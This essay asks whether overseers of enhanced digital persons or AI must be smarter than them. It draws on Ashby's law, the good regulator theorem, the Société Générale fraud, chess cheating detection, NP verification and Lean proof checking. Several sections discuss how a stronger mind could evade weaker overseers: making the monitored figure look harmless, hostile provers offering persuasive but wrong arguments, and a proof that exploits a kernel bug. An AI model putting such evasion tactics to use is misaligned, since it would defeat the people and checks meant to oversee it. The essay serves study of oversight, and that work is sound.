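# Must overseers be smarter than the minds they oversee?

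## Digital persons, enhancement and what overseeing means

A digital person is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Technicians might scan a human mind and reproduce it in software, which most writers call uploading, or programmers might create a mind in software from scratch. Philosophers and futurists are interested in digital persons largely because they might enhance themselves, raising their own reasoning power, speed or knowledge in ways no biological human can. Some of these writers hold that a society containing enhanced digital persons stays safe only if its overseers (the people, institutions or machines that detect, judge and stop prohibited conduct) are always smarter than those persons. Yet weaker parties routinely check stronger ones in audits, courts and parts of mathematics, though it is an open question how far that experience applies to overseeing enhanced digital persons.

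### What a digital person would be

In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky explains digital people using a video game. A 1997 football game had a crude version of the player Jerry Rice, who ran and caught roughly as the real man did. Karnofsky imagines later versions so accurate that the simulated Rice gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. He would call this simulated Rice a digital person who could hold down a remote job.

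Matching someone's behaviour is less demanding than it sounds, though. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

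Would either be a person? Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds with experiences are possible in principle and a 65% chance that they will exist by 2100. Belrose, who used to research how AI systems work internally, disagrees. *AIs are not people* (2026) argues that software can never be conscious because anyone can copy, reset and replay it, while a living organism changes irreversibly.

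An operator can pause or delete a suspicious program on a hunch. But if the program is a person, deleting it is killing it and reading its thoughts is a search, so the overseer needs grounds for both.

No digital person exists, let alone a society of them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* described basic models covering nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly, and put human emulation a few decades away. Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. The team will train it on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's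 *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Functional MRI, one of the project's main tools, cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense above. Digital persons could arrive sooner by other routes, for instance if AI speeds up neuroscience.

The evidence about overseeing them therefore has to come from mathematics, human institutions, and experiments with present AI systems. Those experiments measure whether a weaker judge can tell good work from bad, so they are relevant whether or not the systems are persons.

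### Speed, copies and self-alteration

Speed is the simplest advantage. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests far larger speedups, perhaps by factors of thousands or millions. At a thousandfold speedup, the mind under inspection would live through about eleven months while its inspector slept for eight hours.

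More hardware does not always mean more speed. By Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, if a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n). If f is 0.9, even unlimited processors give only a tenfold speedup. The extra hardware might instead let a mind consider more at once or follow more trains of thought, which is a different kind of enhancement.

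Digital minds could also multiply much faster than people. A child needs two or three decades before doing much productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only a computer to run on. Karnofsky suggests that a digital person could make hundreds of copies of itself, set each to a different approach to a problem, and then multiply the one that did best. Sotala also estimates that a criminal digital mind might run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers, if it captured as many as the best malware authors of 2012 did and each was a hundred times as powerful as a computer of that year. That figure assumes a mind that needs very little computing power. The lowest of the likely requirements that Sotala quotes for an upload is 100,000 times greater, and the same hijacked network could not run even one such upload at human speed.

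Digital minds could also edit themselves. An upload would struggle to work out which changes to make, since nobody designed the brain to be readable, but it could use trial and error, applying thousands of different alterations to thousands of copies, testing them all for a long time, and keeping the improvements. If the copies are persons, deleting the failures would itself be a crime. Each improvement might then make further improvements easier. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at all such activities could design even better machines.

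Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* argues that one enhanced person could endanger many others, because an upload keeps human motives. Most people have a conscience and care somewhat about others, but they also look after themselves, which is why societies need police and locks. Law enforcement copes, even though many crimes go unsolved, because no criminal is vastly more capable than everyone else, but enhancement could create one who is. Dearnaley imagines someone who has upgraded to an IQ of 1,000 and then meets a person with Stalin's morals who has reached 10,000. Early enhancement doesn't protect the first person, so most uploads have as much to fear from the most enhanced person as biological humans do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds the concern that an uploaded human would be both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

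Digital minds are also unusually vulnerable to attack. An invader who massacres a human population destroys the economy along with it. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its output, which makes attacking more tempting. An attacker with a copy of somebody's mind could experiment on it in private until some manipulation worked, then use that manipulation on every other copy of the same person.

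Whether a runaway leader would emerge depends on how quickly each improvement makes the next one easier and on whether rivals can keep up. Nobody has data on either, but the danger is plausible enough to need a policy.

### Three policies

A society could cap the intelligence of every mind, overseers included. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a hard limit of this kind on the computation used to train AI systems and the speed at which they run. Chips could enforce it by preventing a model from running above a certain speed, by connecting only to approved chips, or by shutting down when a metered licence expires. Such a limit is attractive because an inspector can measure computation without understanding the thoughts it produces. However, a cap would also restrict every citizen who would have used enhancement harmlessly. And because it would limit each mind's intelligence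 but not the number of minds, a thousand cooperating copies might all sit just below it.

The second policy lets citizens enhance themselves but enhances the overseers in step, so that the overseers always stay ahead. In Dearnaley's version, an AI-run legal system is "at least twice as smart" as the smartest upload. This keeps the benefits of enhancement, but it also makes the overseers the most dangerous minds in the society, and someone needs a reason to trust them.

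Under the third policy, citizens may outgrow their overseers, but they must show that what they propose is permitted, in a form the overseers can test. Bostrom and Shulman give an example in which two rivals want a piece of software to enforce a treaty between them, and the less sophisticated one fears hidden tricks in anything the other builds. So the less sophisticated party designs the enforcer and the more sophisticated party inspects it. This arrangement fails if the less sophisticated party cannot design a good enough enforcer. The third policy has the same weakness, since for some tasks there may be nothing useful the overseers can do.

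A society might combine these policies by capping speed and copying, which are easy to measure, and relying on checking for the rest. Even a strict cap needs someone to catch the people who break it.

### Detecting, judging and stopping

An overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, decide whether it is, and then end it. A fraud at the French bank Société Générale shows how different those jobs are. In January 2008 Jérôme Kerviel, a trader there, built up an unauthorised bet of EUR 49 billion on stock-index futures. Once the bank had closed it out, his dealings had lost EUR 4.9 billion overall. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors, explains how he hid his positions. Among other methods, he entered 947 fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out his real risks, then withdrew each one before anybody asked the supposed counterparty to confirm it.

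Detection mostly worked. Kerviel's trades set off 93 alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. There were gaps because the bank did not monitor trades that were later cancelled, but filling them would have taken broader records and more attention, not a talent for trading.

The bank failed at judging. Staff accepted Kerviel's explanations, which he backed with forged emails on seven occasions. His manager from April 2007 had no specific knowledge of trading. The manager did check the desk's net position against its limit, but the fictitious trades had already made that number look harmless. The inspectors concluded that the fraud would have been exposed by two tools the manager neglected, one explaining profits and losses and the other listing each day's trades. For 2007, Kerviel also declared EUR 25 million in profits from trading on the bank's own account, while the strategy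 supposedly behind them had earned about EUR 3 million. Catching this required knowing what normal profits look like and being willing to doubt a successful colleague.

Stopping Kerviel took authority and money, but by then nobody had to outwit him. France's central bank governor, Christian Noyer, approved closing the positions on 20 January, according to Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*, and the bank closed them in three days. The delay made this expensive, because the hidden position had grown about ninefold from EUR 5.5 billion in late March 2007.

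Kerviel was not vastly more intelligent than the people around him, so his case cannot show what happens when the gap in intelligence is large. It does show that overseers can fail without being outclassed, and that better reasoning would have helped with only part of their work.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible view from theory in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a human overseer of an AI system is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Detecting and judging depend mainly on knowledge, and stopping depends mainly on causal power. Superior intelligence is not among the conditions, and Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer can be ignorant of some things and still know enough. But a much stronger mind could attack any of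 the four conditions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of an overseer who acts under threat and so no longer controls what they do, however well they understand the situation.

### What "weaker" can mean

One party can be behind another in reasoning power, speed, knowledge, numbers, access to the other's inner workings, or authority. It can easily be behind in some of these but not others. Société Générale's controllers knew less than Kerviel about what he was doing. There were also too few of them. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found a "mismatch" between the resources for control and the volume of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. But the controllers could open the records of his trades, and his superiors had the authority to take him off the desk.

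Among digital persons the differences could be far more extreme. One mind might reason no better than an average human but run a thousand times faster. A brilliant mind might run on hardware controlled by someone much less intelligent, who could slow it down or send in an inspector to examine its private computer. Sotala draws a related distinction between intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and optimization power, its overall ability to get what it wants, which also depends on allies and resources. An overseer can be less intelligent than the mind it oversees and still have more optimization power.

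"Smarter" needs a measure before anyone can test a claim about it. Dearnaley's IQ of 10,000 has no meaning on the IQ scale, which ranks people against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. "Twice as smart" has no meaning on that scale either. A usable statement of the capability gap would specify, for example, how many times faster one party thinks, or what share of a given set of problems it can solve and the other cannot.

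## The argument that an overseer must be the smarter party

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley considers a society whose members' IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three. He thinks the only practical way to stop the smartest from exploiting everyone else there is a legal system run by a well-aligned AI "at least twice as smart" as the smartest upload. A well-aligned AI, in his sense, wants nothing for itself and values its own survival only so that it can keep helping people.

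Dearnaley's reasons are that uploads keep human self-interest and that "competing with anything a lot smarter than you is a losing game". Losing could also be worse than life under any human dictator, because he expects thought police, torture and mind control to work far better in a virtual world. He also mentions milder controls, such as forbidding uploads from using most of their digital advantages, making them give up mental privacy, or requiring changes to their minds that make them care more about others. Such rules need an enforcer, and he again has a superhuman AI legal system in mind.

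Dearnaley moves quickly from the danger to the remedy and doesn't spell out why only a smarter overseer would do. The argument he needs is something like this:

1. A mind much smarter than its overseer can find ways to break the rules that the overseer won't recognise as violations.
2. Some of the minds that can do this will want to.
3. Overseeing a mind consists in recognising its violations, so that someone can stop them.
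4. Therefore an overseer must be at least as smart as the smartest mind it oversees.

This argument supports only the conclusion that the overseer must be at least as smart. Dearnaley doesn't derive his factor of two, though it's easy to see why an overseer might need some margin, since a criminal needs to find only one gap while the overseer has to close all of them.

### Objections to the premises

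Extra intelligence doesn't always help a rule-breaker. No mind can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, because there is no better play to find. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point about any domain so simple and closed that we may already know the best play. Some rules apply in domains that are nearly this simple. For example, if a digital person may run only one copy of itself, and an inspector can count every process on every computer, extra intelligence would do little to help that person run a second copy undetected.

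A defender of the argument can reply that few real domains stay closed. Someone could bribe the inspector, or hide a copy inside a program that looks like something else. A clever violator also chooses where to attack, as Kerviel did at Société Générale by making the number his manager checked look harmless. So the premise looks right for open-ended settings and wrong for some narrow rules, and a society can partly choose which kind of rule it writes. People also discover many violations eventually, since a stolen fortune is missing however the thief took it, so the worrying violations are those that nobody notices until the damage is permanent.

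Perhaps a society could alter the enhanced persons who might want to break its rules. One reader replied to *3. Uploading* that scientists with full access to an emulated brain could probably make it far better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network, but admitted that experimenting on a human mind like this is dystopian. Dearnaley had already argued in his essay that working out how to give an upload the morals of an angel is harder than doing it for an AI, and that every upload would then have to agree to the procedure.

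He also considers the hope that abundance will remove the motive, since a would-be dictator could have a virtual palace full of virtual servants for almost nothing. But people also want security, admiration and power over others, and a dictator who has made many enemies can't safely retire. This premise is the hardest to deny, and it holds even if there are only a few such people. If one enhanced person in ten thousand would commit a serious crime given the chance, a million enhanced people would include a hundred who would.

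The claim that oversight consists in recognising violations is weaker. Another reader of the essay suggested that a society could power down troublemakers or copy them less often. A power switch works however intelligent the mind is. Barriers can also work without anyone recognising a violation. A computer with no network connection, for example, keeps in every program it runs. The best reply is that somebody still has to decide whom to switch off, and if these are persons with rights, a hunch isn't good enough. So barriers and switches reduce the need to recognise violations but don't eliminate it.

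Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The overseer could instead require citizens to show that their proposals are permitted, which would work wherever checking such a demonstration is easier than producing one.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The idea that a controller must match what it controls is much older than Dearnaley's essay. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found the study of control systems, proved a theorem along these lines in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He describes a game between two players, D (the source of disturbances) and R (the regulator). D picks a row of a table, then R sees D's choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and R aims for a good one. Ashby adds the restriction that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R always makes the same move, every change in D's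 move changes the outcome.

Suppose the table has r rows and c columns. A given outcome appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most c times in the whole table, and R can steer at most c rows to it. Dealing with all r rows therefore leaves at least r/c different outcomes. With 8 disturbances and 2 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain. This table reaches that minimum:

| D's move | Response A | Response B |
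|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | e | a |
| 3 | b | f |
| 4 | f | b |
| 5 | c | g |
| 6 | g | c |
| 7 | d | h |
| 8 | h | d |

If R answers odd rows with A and even rows with B, the outcome is always a, b, c or d. If those four are acceptable, R wins every time with a quarter as many moves as D. If only a is acceptable, R wins in two of the eight rows. In some tables, R can't reach the minimum number of outcomes. For example, if column B were identical to column A, R's choice would make no difference and all eight outcomes would remain.

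Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measures it in logarithms. In bits, D's variety here is 3 and R's is 1, so the variety of outcomes must be at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. In general, V(outcome) ≥ V(D) − V(R), which is the law of requisite variety. The law seems to support Dearnaley's argument, because a smarter mind can think of more ways to cause trouble, which adds rows to the table, so its overseer needs more columns.

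However, the law concerns the number of distinct responses an overseer can give, which isn't the same as intelligence. A hundred dull clerks can together give more distinct responses than one genius. An overseer also doesn't need to force a single outcome. A free society needs to exclude only the harmful outcomes, and the enormous range it accepts may be large enough to make up for a shortage of responses.

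The law's result also depends on the restriction on repeated outcomes. Suppose one of the overseer's responses is to cancel whatever the citizen has just tried to do. Every entry in that column is then the same outcome, which the overseer can force without knowing what the citizen tried. Ashby gives a more general version of the law for tables in which each outcome appears k times in a column, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). With k = 2, the 8 disturbances and 2 responses leave at least 2 outcomes instead of 4. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on a cybernetics website, calls this reduction buffering. Ashby's example of a passive defence is a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing. He contrasts it with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to read and parry each attack. Dearnaley's argument assumes that every overseer, like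 the fencer, has to work out what the other party is doing and respond to it.

Cancelling has limits. Nobody can cancel a murder afterwards, and a society that cancelled everything would be unliveable, so the overseer has to know when to cancel. Ashby's game makes this easier because R always sees D's move, but Dearnaley worries that the overseer won't understand what it sees.

Ashby also proves a version of the law that covers this, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If H(R) is the uncertainty in R's moves and H(R|D) is the part that remains once D's move is known, then H(outcome) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Suppose the eight disturbances above are equally likely and R can't tell them apart, so it tosses a coin to choose its response. Then H(R) and H(R|D) are both 1 bit and cancel, so R's two responses don't reduce the 3 bits of uncertainty from D, and half the outcomes are bad.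 To win every time, R needs to know only whether the row is odd or even, which is 1 bit of the 3. The law's most useful lesson for oversight seems to be that an overseer has to make only the distinctions that affect its response, which may be far fewer than the distinctions the other mind can make.

Ashby's law is a more serious problem when one overseer faces many minds. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general gets his information through 10 signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's 10 million, so he can't fully counter them. Making him cleverer wouldn't make the signallers any faster. By the same reasoning, Ashby suggests that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "1 man-power,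 and no more", though he adds that the future would have to test this. An overseer twice as smart as any citizen could have the same trouble with a million citizens, or with a million copies of one citizen.

Estimates like these are loose because nobody has a list of everything an enhanced person could do. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to institutions and nations "more art than science".

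### Good regulators and models

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a more modest theorem than their paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests. If an overseer had to contain a working model of the mind it oversees, it is hard to see how a much weaker mind could oversee it.

In their setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it. They then prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this always takes the same action in the same state, so R is a function of S.

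To prove the theorem, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. It could make Z more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more likely overall, so it wasn't optimal. If several actions lead to the same outcome, choosing among them at random has no benefit, so the simplest regulator always takes the same one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose its action in one of them gets the usual outcome five times in six and a different one otherwise, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always takes the action that leads to the usual outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

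The "model" in the title is just this function from states to actions. Conant and Ashby concede that equally successful regulators needn't be models, although they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied that state as its output could count as a model without having worked anything out. *A Straightforward Explanation* adds that in some setups the best regulator does the same thing whatever the system does, so it is hardly a model. Low entropy also isn't the same as a good result, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would have very predictable outcomes.

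The rule "A for odd rows, B for even rows" in the table above meets Conant and Ashby's conditions if the eight rows are equally likely. It is a model of D in their sense, and it contains one bit of information. So even a correct theorem about such models wouldn't show that the regulator must be as complex as the system, let alone as intelligent.

Two later repairs are more informative. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a good regulator as one that, given a suitable starting point, can keep the combined system of regulator and environment within a set of good states indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, and this is how Virgo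 and colleagues explain why many simple artificial creatures can do their tasks with no apparent model.

Wentworth instead looks for conditions that force a regulator to keep a real model. In his version, the regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which of many problems it has to solve. If the problems are varied enough, and the regulator must act optimally on all of them while storing as little as possible, its summary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states. Of the theorems, this one comes closest to supporting Dearnaley. An overseer who must be ready for any question about an enhanced person, and must answer each one as well as the evidence allows, needs a rich picture of that person. An overseer who has only a few fixed questions, or who can settle for adequate answers, doesn't. Wentworth's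 theorem also doesn't require either party to be better at reasoning.

### Predicting a stronger player

The argument probably appeals to people largely because they think nobody can anticipate a smarter mind. The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital quotes Vinge recalling that the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The same problem arises in chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted.

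Yet Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and a weak player facing it could predict the result with great confidence. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You are equally uncertain about either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably stronger than you realized if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

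An overseer can know things about a smarter mind, including what it is likely to achieve. But if a much smarter mind sets out to commit a fraud, the overseer should expect, by the same reasoning, that it will succeed in some way nobody foresaw.

However, enforcing rules is a different task from winning. An arbiter who would lose badly to Deep Blue can still check whether a bishop has moved along a diagonal. The arbiter needs the rules and the positions before and after the move, but doesn't need to know why the move was good. A society may not be able to write its important laws this way, because "don't manipulate people" is much harder to apply than "don't move a bishop sideways".

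Chess's ban on computer help is also hard to enforce, because every move a cheat makes may be legal. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes a statistical approach. Strong chess programs assign a value to every legal move, and Regan's model combines those values with a profile of the player's skill to estimate the probability of each move. An investigator can then check whether someone's choices are too good for a player of that skill. However, *Stopped watches and data analytics* (Regan, 2017) describes an expanded version that fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply but gave almost no probability to some moves that people had played, so an overseer relying on it could have accused honest players.

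Regan doesn't have to outplay the grandmasters he investigates, which counts against the idea that overseers must be smarter. But his method depends on programs that play better than the grandmasters. Those programs only score positions, so nobody has to give them authority over the players or worry about their ambitions. Overseers needn't be smarter themselves if they can always use a stronger tool of this kind, but there may be no such tool for overseeing the most capable mind in a society.

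### Who oversees the smartest overseer

Dearnaley's policy has the same problem at the top. If only a smarter mind can oversee another, the smartest citizen needs a smarter overseer, which needs a still smarter one, and so on. Any society has a finite number of minds, so the chain ends with an overseer that nobody can oversee, and adding another level only makes that unsupervised mind more powerful.

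The numbered argument requires an overseer only to be as smart as the mind it oversees, so two equally capable overseers could meet the requirement by watching each other. Dearnaley can't use this solution if overseers need to be twice as smart. The two overseers might also share the same faults, or collude and split the gains.

Otherwise, the policy of leading overseers needs either a top overseer that people trust without checking it, or weaker parties who can check it. If weaker parties can check the most powerful mind in the society, then the claim that only the smarter can oversee is false, and it is fair to ask why they couldn't check the enhanced citizens in the same way.

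The defender answers that the top overseer is a different kind of mind. Uploads need policing because they inherit human self-interest, whereas engineers could design an AI without it. Dearnaley compares such an AI to an angel that people could safely trust even with absolute power. If he is right, the chain can end with that AI, because the premise about wanting to break the rules doesn't apply to it. This position is consistent, and it explains why he thinks solving AI alignment has to come before uploading.

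But people less intelligent than the AI will have to establish that it really is like that, and they can't do so by working out everything it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who approves the design of a smarter successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. They have to rely on more abstract reasoning that the successor will pursue the right goal whatever it observes.

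So the defender, too, relies on a weaker party judging a stronger one. He can say that this judgment is easier, because engineers can inspect every part of the design before the AI has any power, while police have to catch a criminal who is hiding evidence. But an AI with bad goals might also hide evidence, and a mistake about the top overseer would be far worse than a mistake about one citizen. Dearnaley himself calls creating a trustworthy AI "a very hard technical task", and his policy also depends on people being able to certify that a whole mind is trustworthy.

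## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

A weaker party has its best chance of judging a stronger one when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Someone who couldn't solve an equation can still plug in a proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail when checking is easier, and their results also help explain why it often isn't.

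### Certificates and NP

Do any of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92 add up to exactly 200? Computer scientists call this the subset sum problem. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2^8 = 256 combinations to try, counting the empty one. But if somebody suggests 14, 41, 66 and 79, you can confirm the answer with three additions. The suggested numbers are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a true claim quick to check. The person who supplies them is the prover, and you are the verifier.

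The gap widens quickly as the list gets longer. With 60 numbers, each dozens of digits long (smaller numbers allow shortcuts), there are about 10^18 combinations. A computer trying a billion a second would need up to 36 years, while checking a certificate takes at most 59 additions. Better methods than trial and error help only up to a point. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an AI-discovered method that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps for n numbers. Ignoring constant factors, that is under a billion steps for 60 numbers. For 200 numbers it is about 3 × 10^29 steps, which would take ten trillion years at a billion a second, while checking a certificate would still take at most 199 additions.

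A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the computer can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, every problem in NP can be solved quickly, and finding an answer is not fundamentally harder than checking one.

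Most experts doubt that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, but nobody has settled the question. AI systems have been settling related ones. One concerned 3SAT, a standard NP problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Many researchers had assumed that solving it takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, an OpenAI model refuted this in October 2026 with a method that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. That is still far slower than any fixed power of n, so the method narrows the gap between finding and checking but does not close it.

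A certificate is useful to an overseer because the check doesn't depend on the prover's ability. You do the same three additions whether the numbers came from a lucky guess or from a mind a million times faster than yours.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Suppose somebody claims instead that no combination of the eight numbers reaches some other target. No single combination can prove this, so the obvious check is to try all 256. Sometimes there is a shorter argument. If every number were even and the target odd, for example, no combination could reach it. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every "no" answer to subset sum, and most complexity theorists think there isn't one.

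Security reviews have the same asymmetry. Suppose a login program reads an eight-character password, where each character has 256 possible values. If one wrong password opens the account, anybody can confirm the flaw by typing it in. Confirming that no wrong password works would mean testing almost 2^64 of them, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion a second. Reading the code is a better method, and there may be a short argument that a carefully written program is safe. But somebody has to find that argument, and for code written by careless or malicious programmers, there is often no such argument to find.

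An overseer should expect to be much better at confirming accusations than at confirming innocence. Finding one forged email is enough to prove forgery, but a clean sample of emails doesn't prove that the rest are genuine. A claim about everything a mind will ever do is even harder to prove.

### Wentworth, Christiano and their commenters

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth says he thinks people find NP too reassuring, since it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

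One commenter replied that you don't have to accept every program you are given. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, you would need a very precise instrument to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if you ask for a program that stops and get one that stops only when it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can send it back. Others added that the prover should supply an argument with the program, and that the verifier can reject any argument too hard to follow.

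The obvious problem is that the prover may be hostile. Another commenter pointed out that such a prover would look for cases that seem clear but aren't, which the verifier would never think to send back. The same commenter doubted the everyday evidence that checking is easy, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that catching fraud is easy only if missing most of it is acceptable. The reply was that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. This seems right when a penalty can deter the crime and a court can remedy it, but not when the crime would let one enhanced person take over permanently.

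They also argued about code. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, so an overseer could have other strong minds report holes. Someone asked how fixing one hole after another could show that none remained, and nobody fully answered. Another worry was that some holes might be too subtle for a weaker judge to recognise even after an explanation. The optimist had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. In software, you can also settle the dispute by carrying out the attack, but nobody can test a claim about, say, the slow manipulation of an electorate this way.

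Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess is that Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, believes checking solutions is generally easy, and that it is therefore reasonable to delegate even alignment research to AI. Christiano may not accept this reading. Wentworth thinks the objects in his own house are evidence that checking is often hard. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his desk or refrigerator, and researched it properly, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix what customers don't notice. One commenter had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features in popular products that they would never have thought of.

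Wentworth's halting example is a weak objection to a policy under which citizens must show that their proposals are permitted. The policy requires only that an honest citizen can usually find a proposal with a checkable argument, but the example is about programs that come with no argument. His example of household goods is more worrying, because the buyer doesn't know what to check.

### The cost of sending things back

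Websites already use this policy. One commenter gave the example of sites that don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They instead offer a simpler formatting language, in which users can't easily write anything harmful, but users lose the harmless things that only raw HTML could do.

The loss could be much larger among enhanced persons. The further a citizen is ahead of the overseer, the more good ideas the citizen will probably have that the overseer can't see the merits of, and a strict overseer would have to refuse them all. Proving a claim can also require giving up privacy. Another commenter noted that after someone multiplies two large primes, which is easy, it is hard for anybody else to confirm that the result has exactly two prime factors. The prover could reveal the factors, but some encryption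 depends on keeping them secret.

Refusing also has to be a safe default, and in an emergency it may not be. A dishonest citizen could wait for an epidemic and then offer a cure that nobody has time to check. Sending work back helps only when the overseer realises that the check has failed. An argument that is persuasive but wrong can hide that failure, so the overseer needs a checker that can't be persuaded.

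### Proof assistants

Mathematicians have such a checker in the proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. Every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules, such as the rule that lets you conclude B from A and "if A then B". Checking a step means mechanically comparing symbols and doesn't require any idea of where the argument is going, so a harder proof may take longer to check but doesn't take more insight.

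Lean is the most prominent proof assistant today. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013, as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the rules, and if it is correct, it will reject an invalid proof even if everything else, including any AI that wrote the proof, is unreliable or dishonest.

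In one case in July 2026, checking an answer was not easier than finding it. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace it with 3N + 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was worthless because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, but an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it too.

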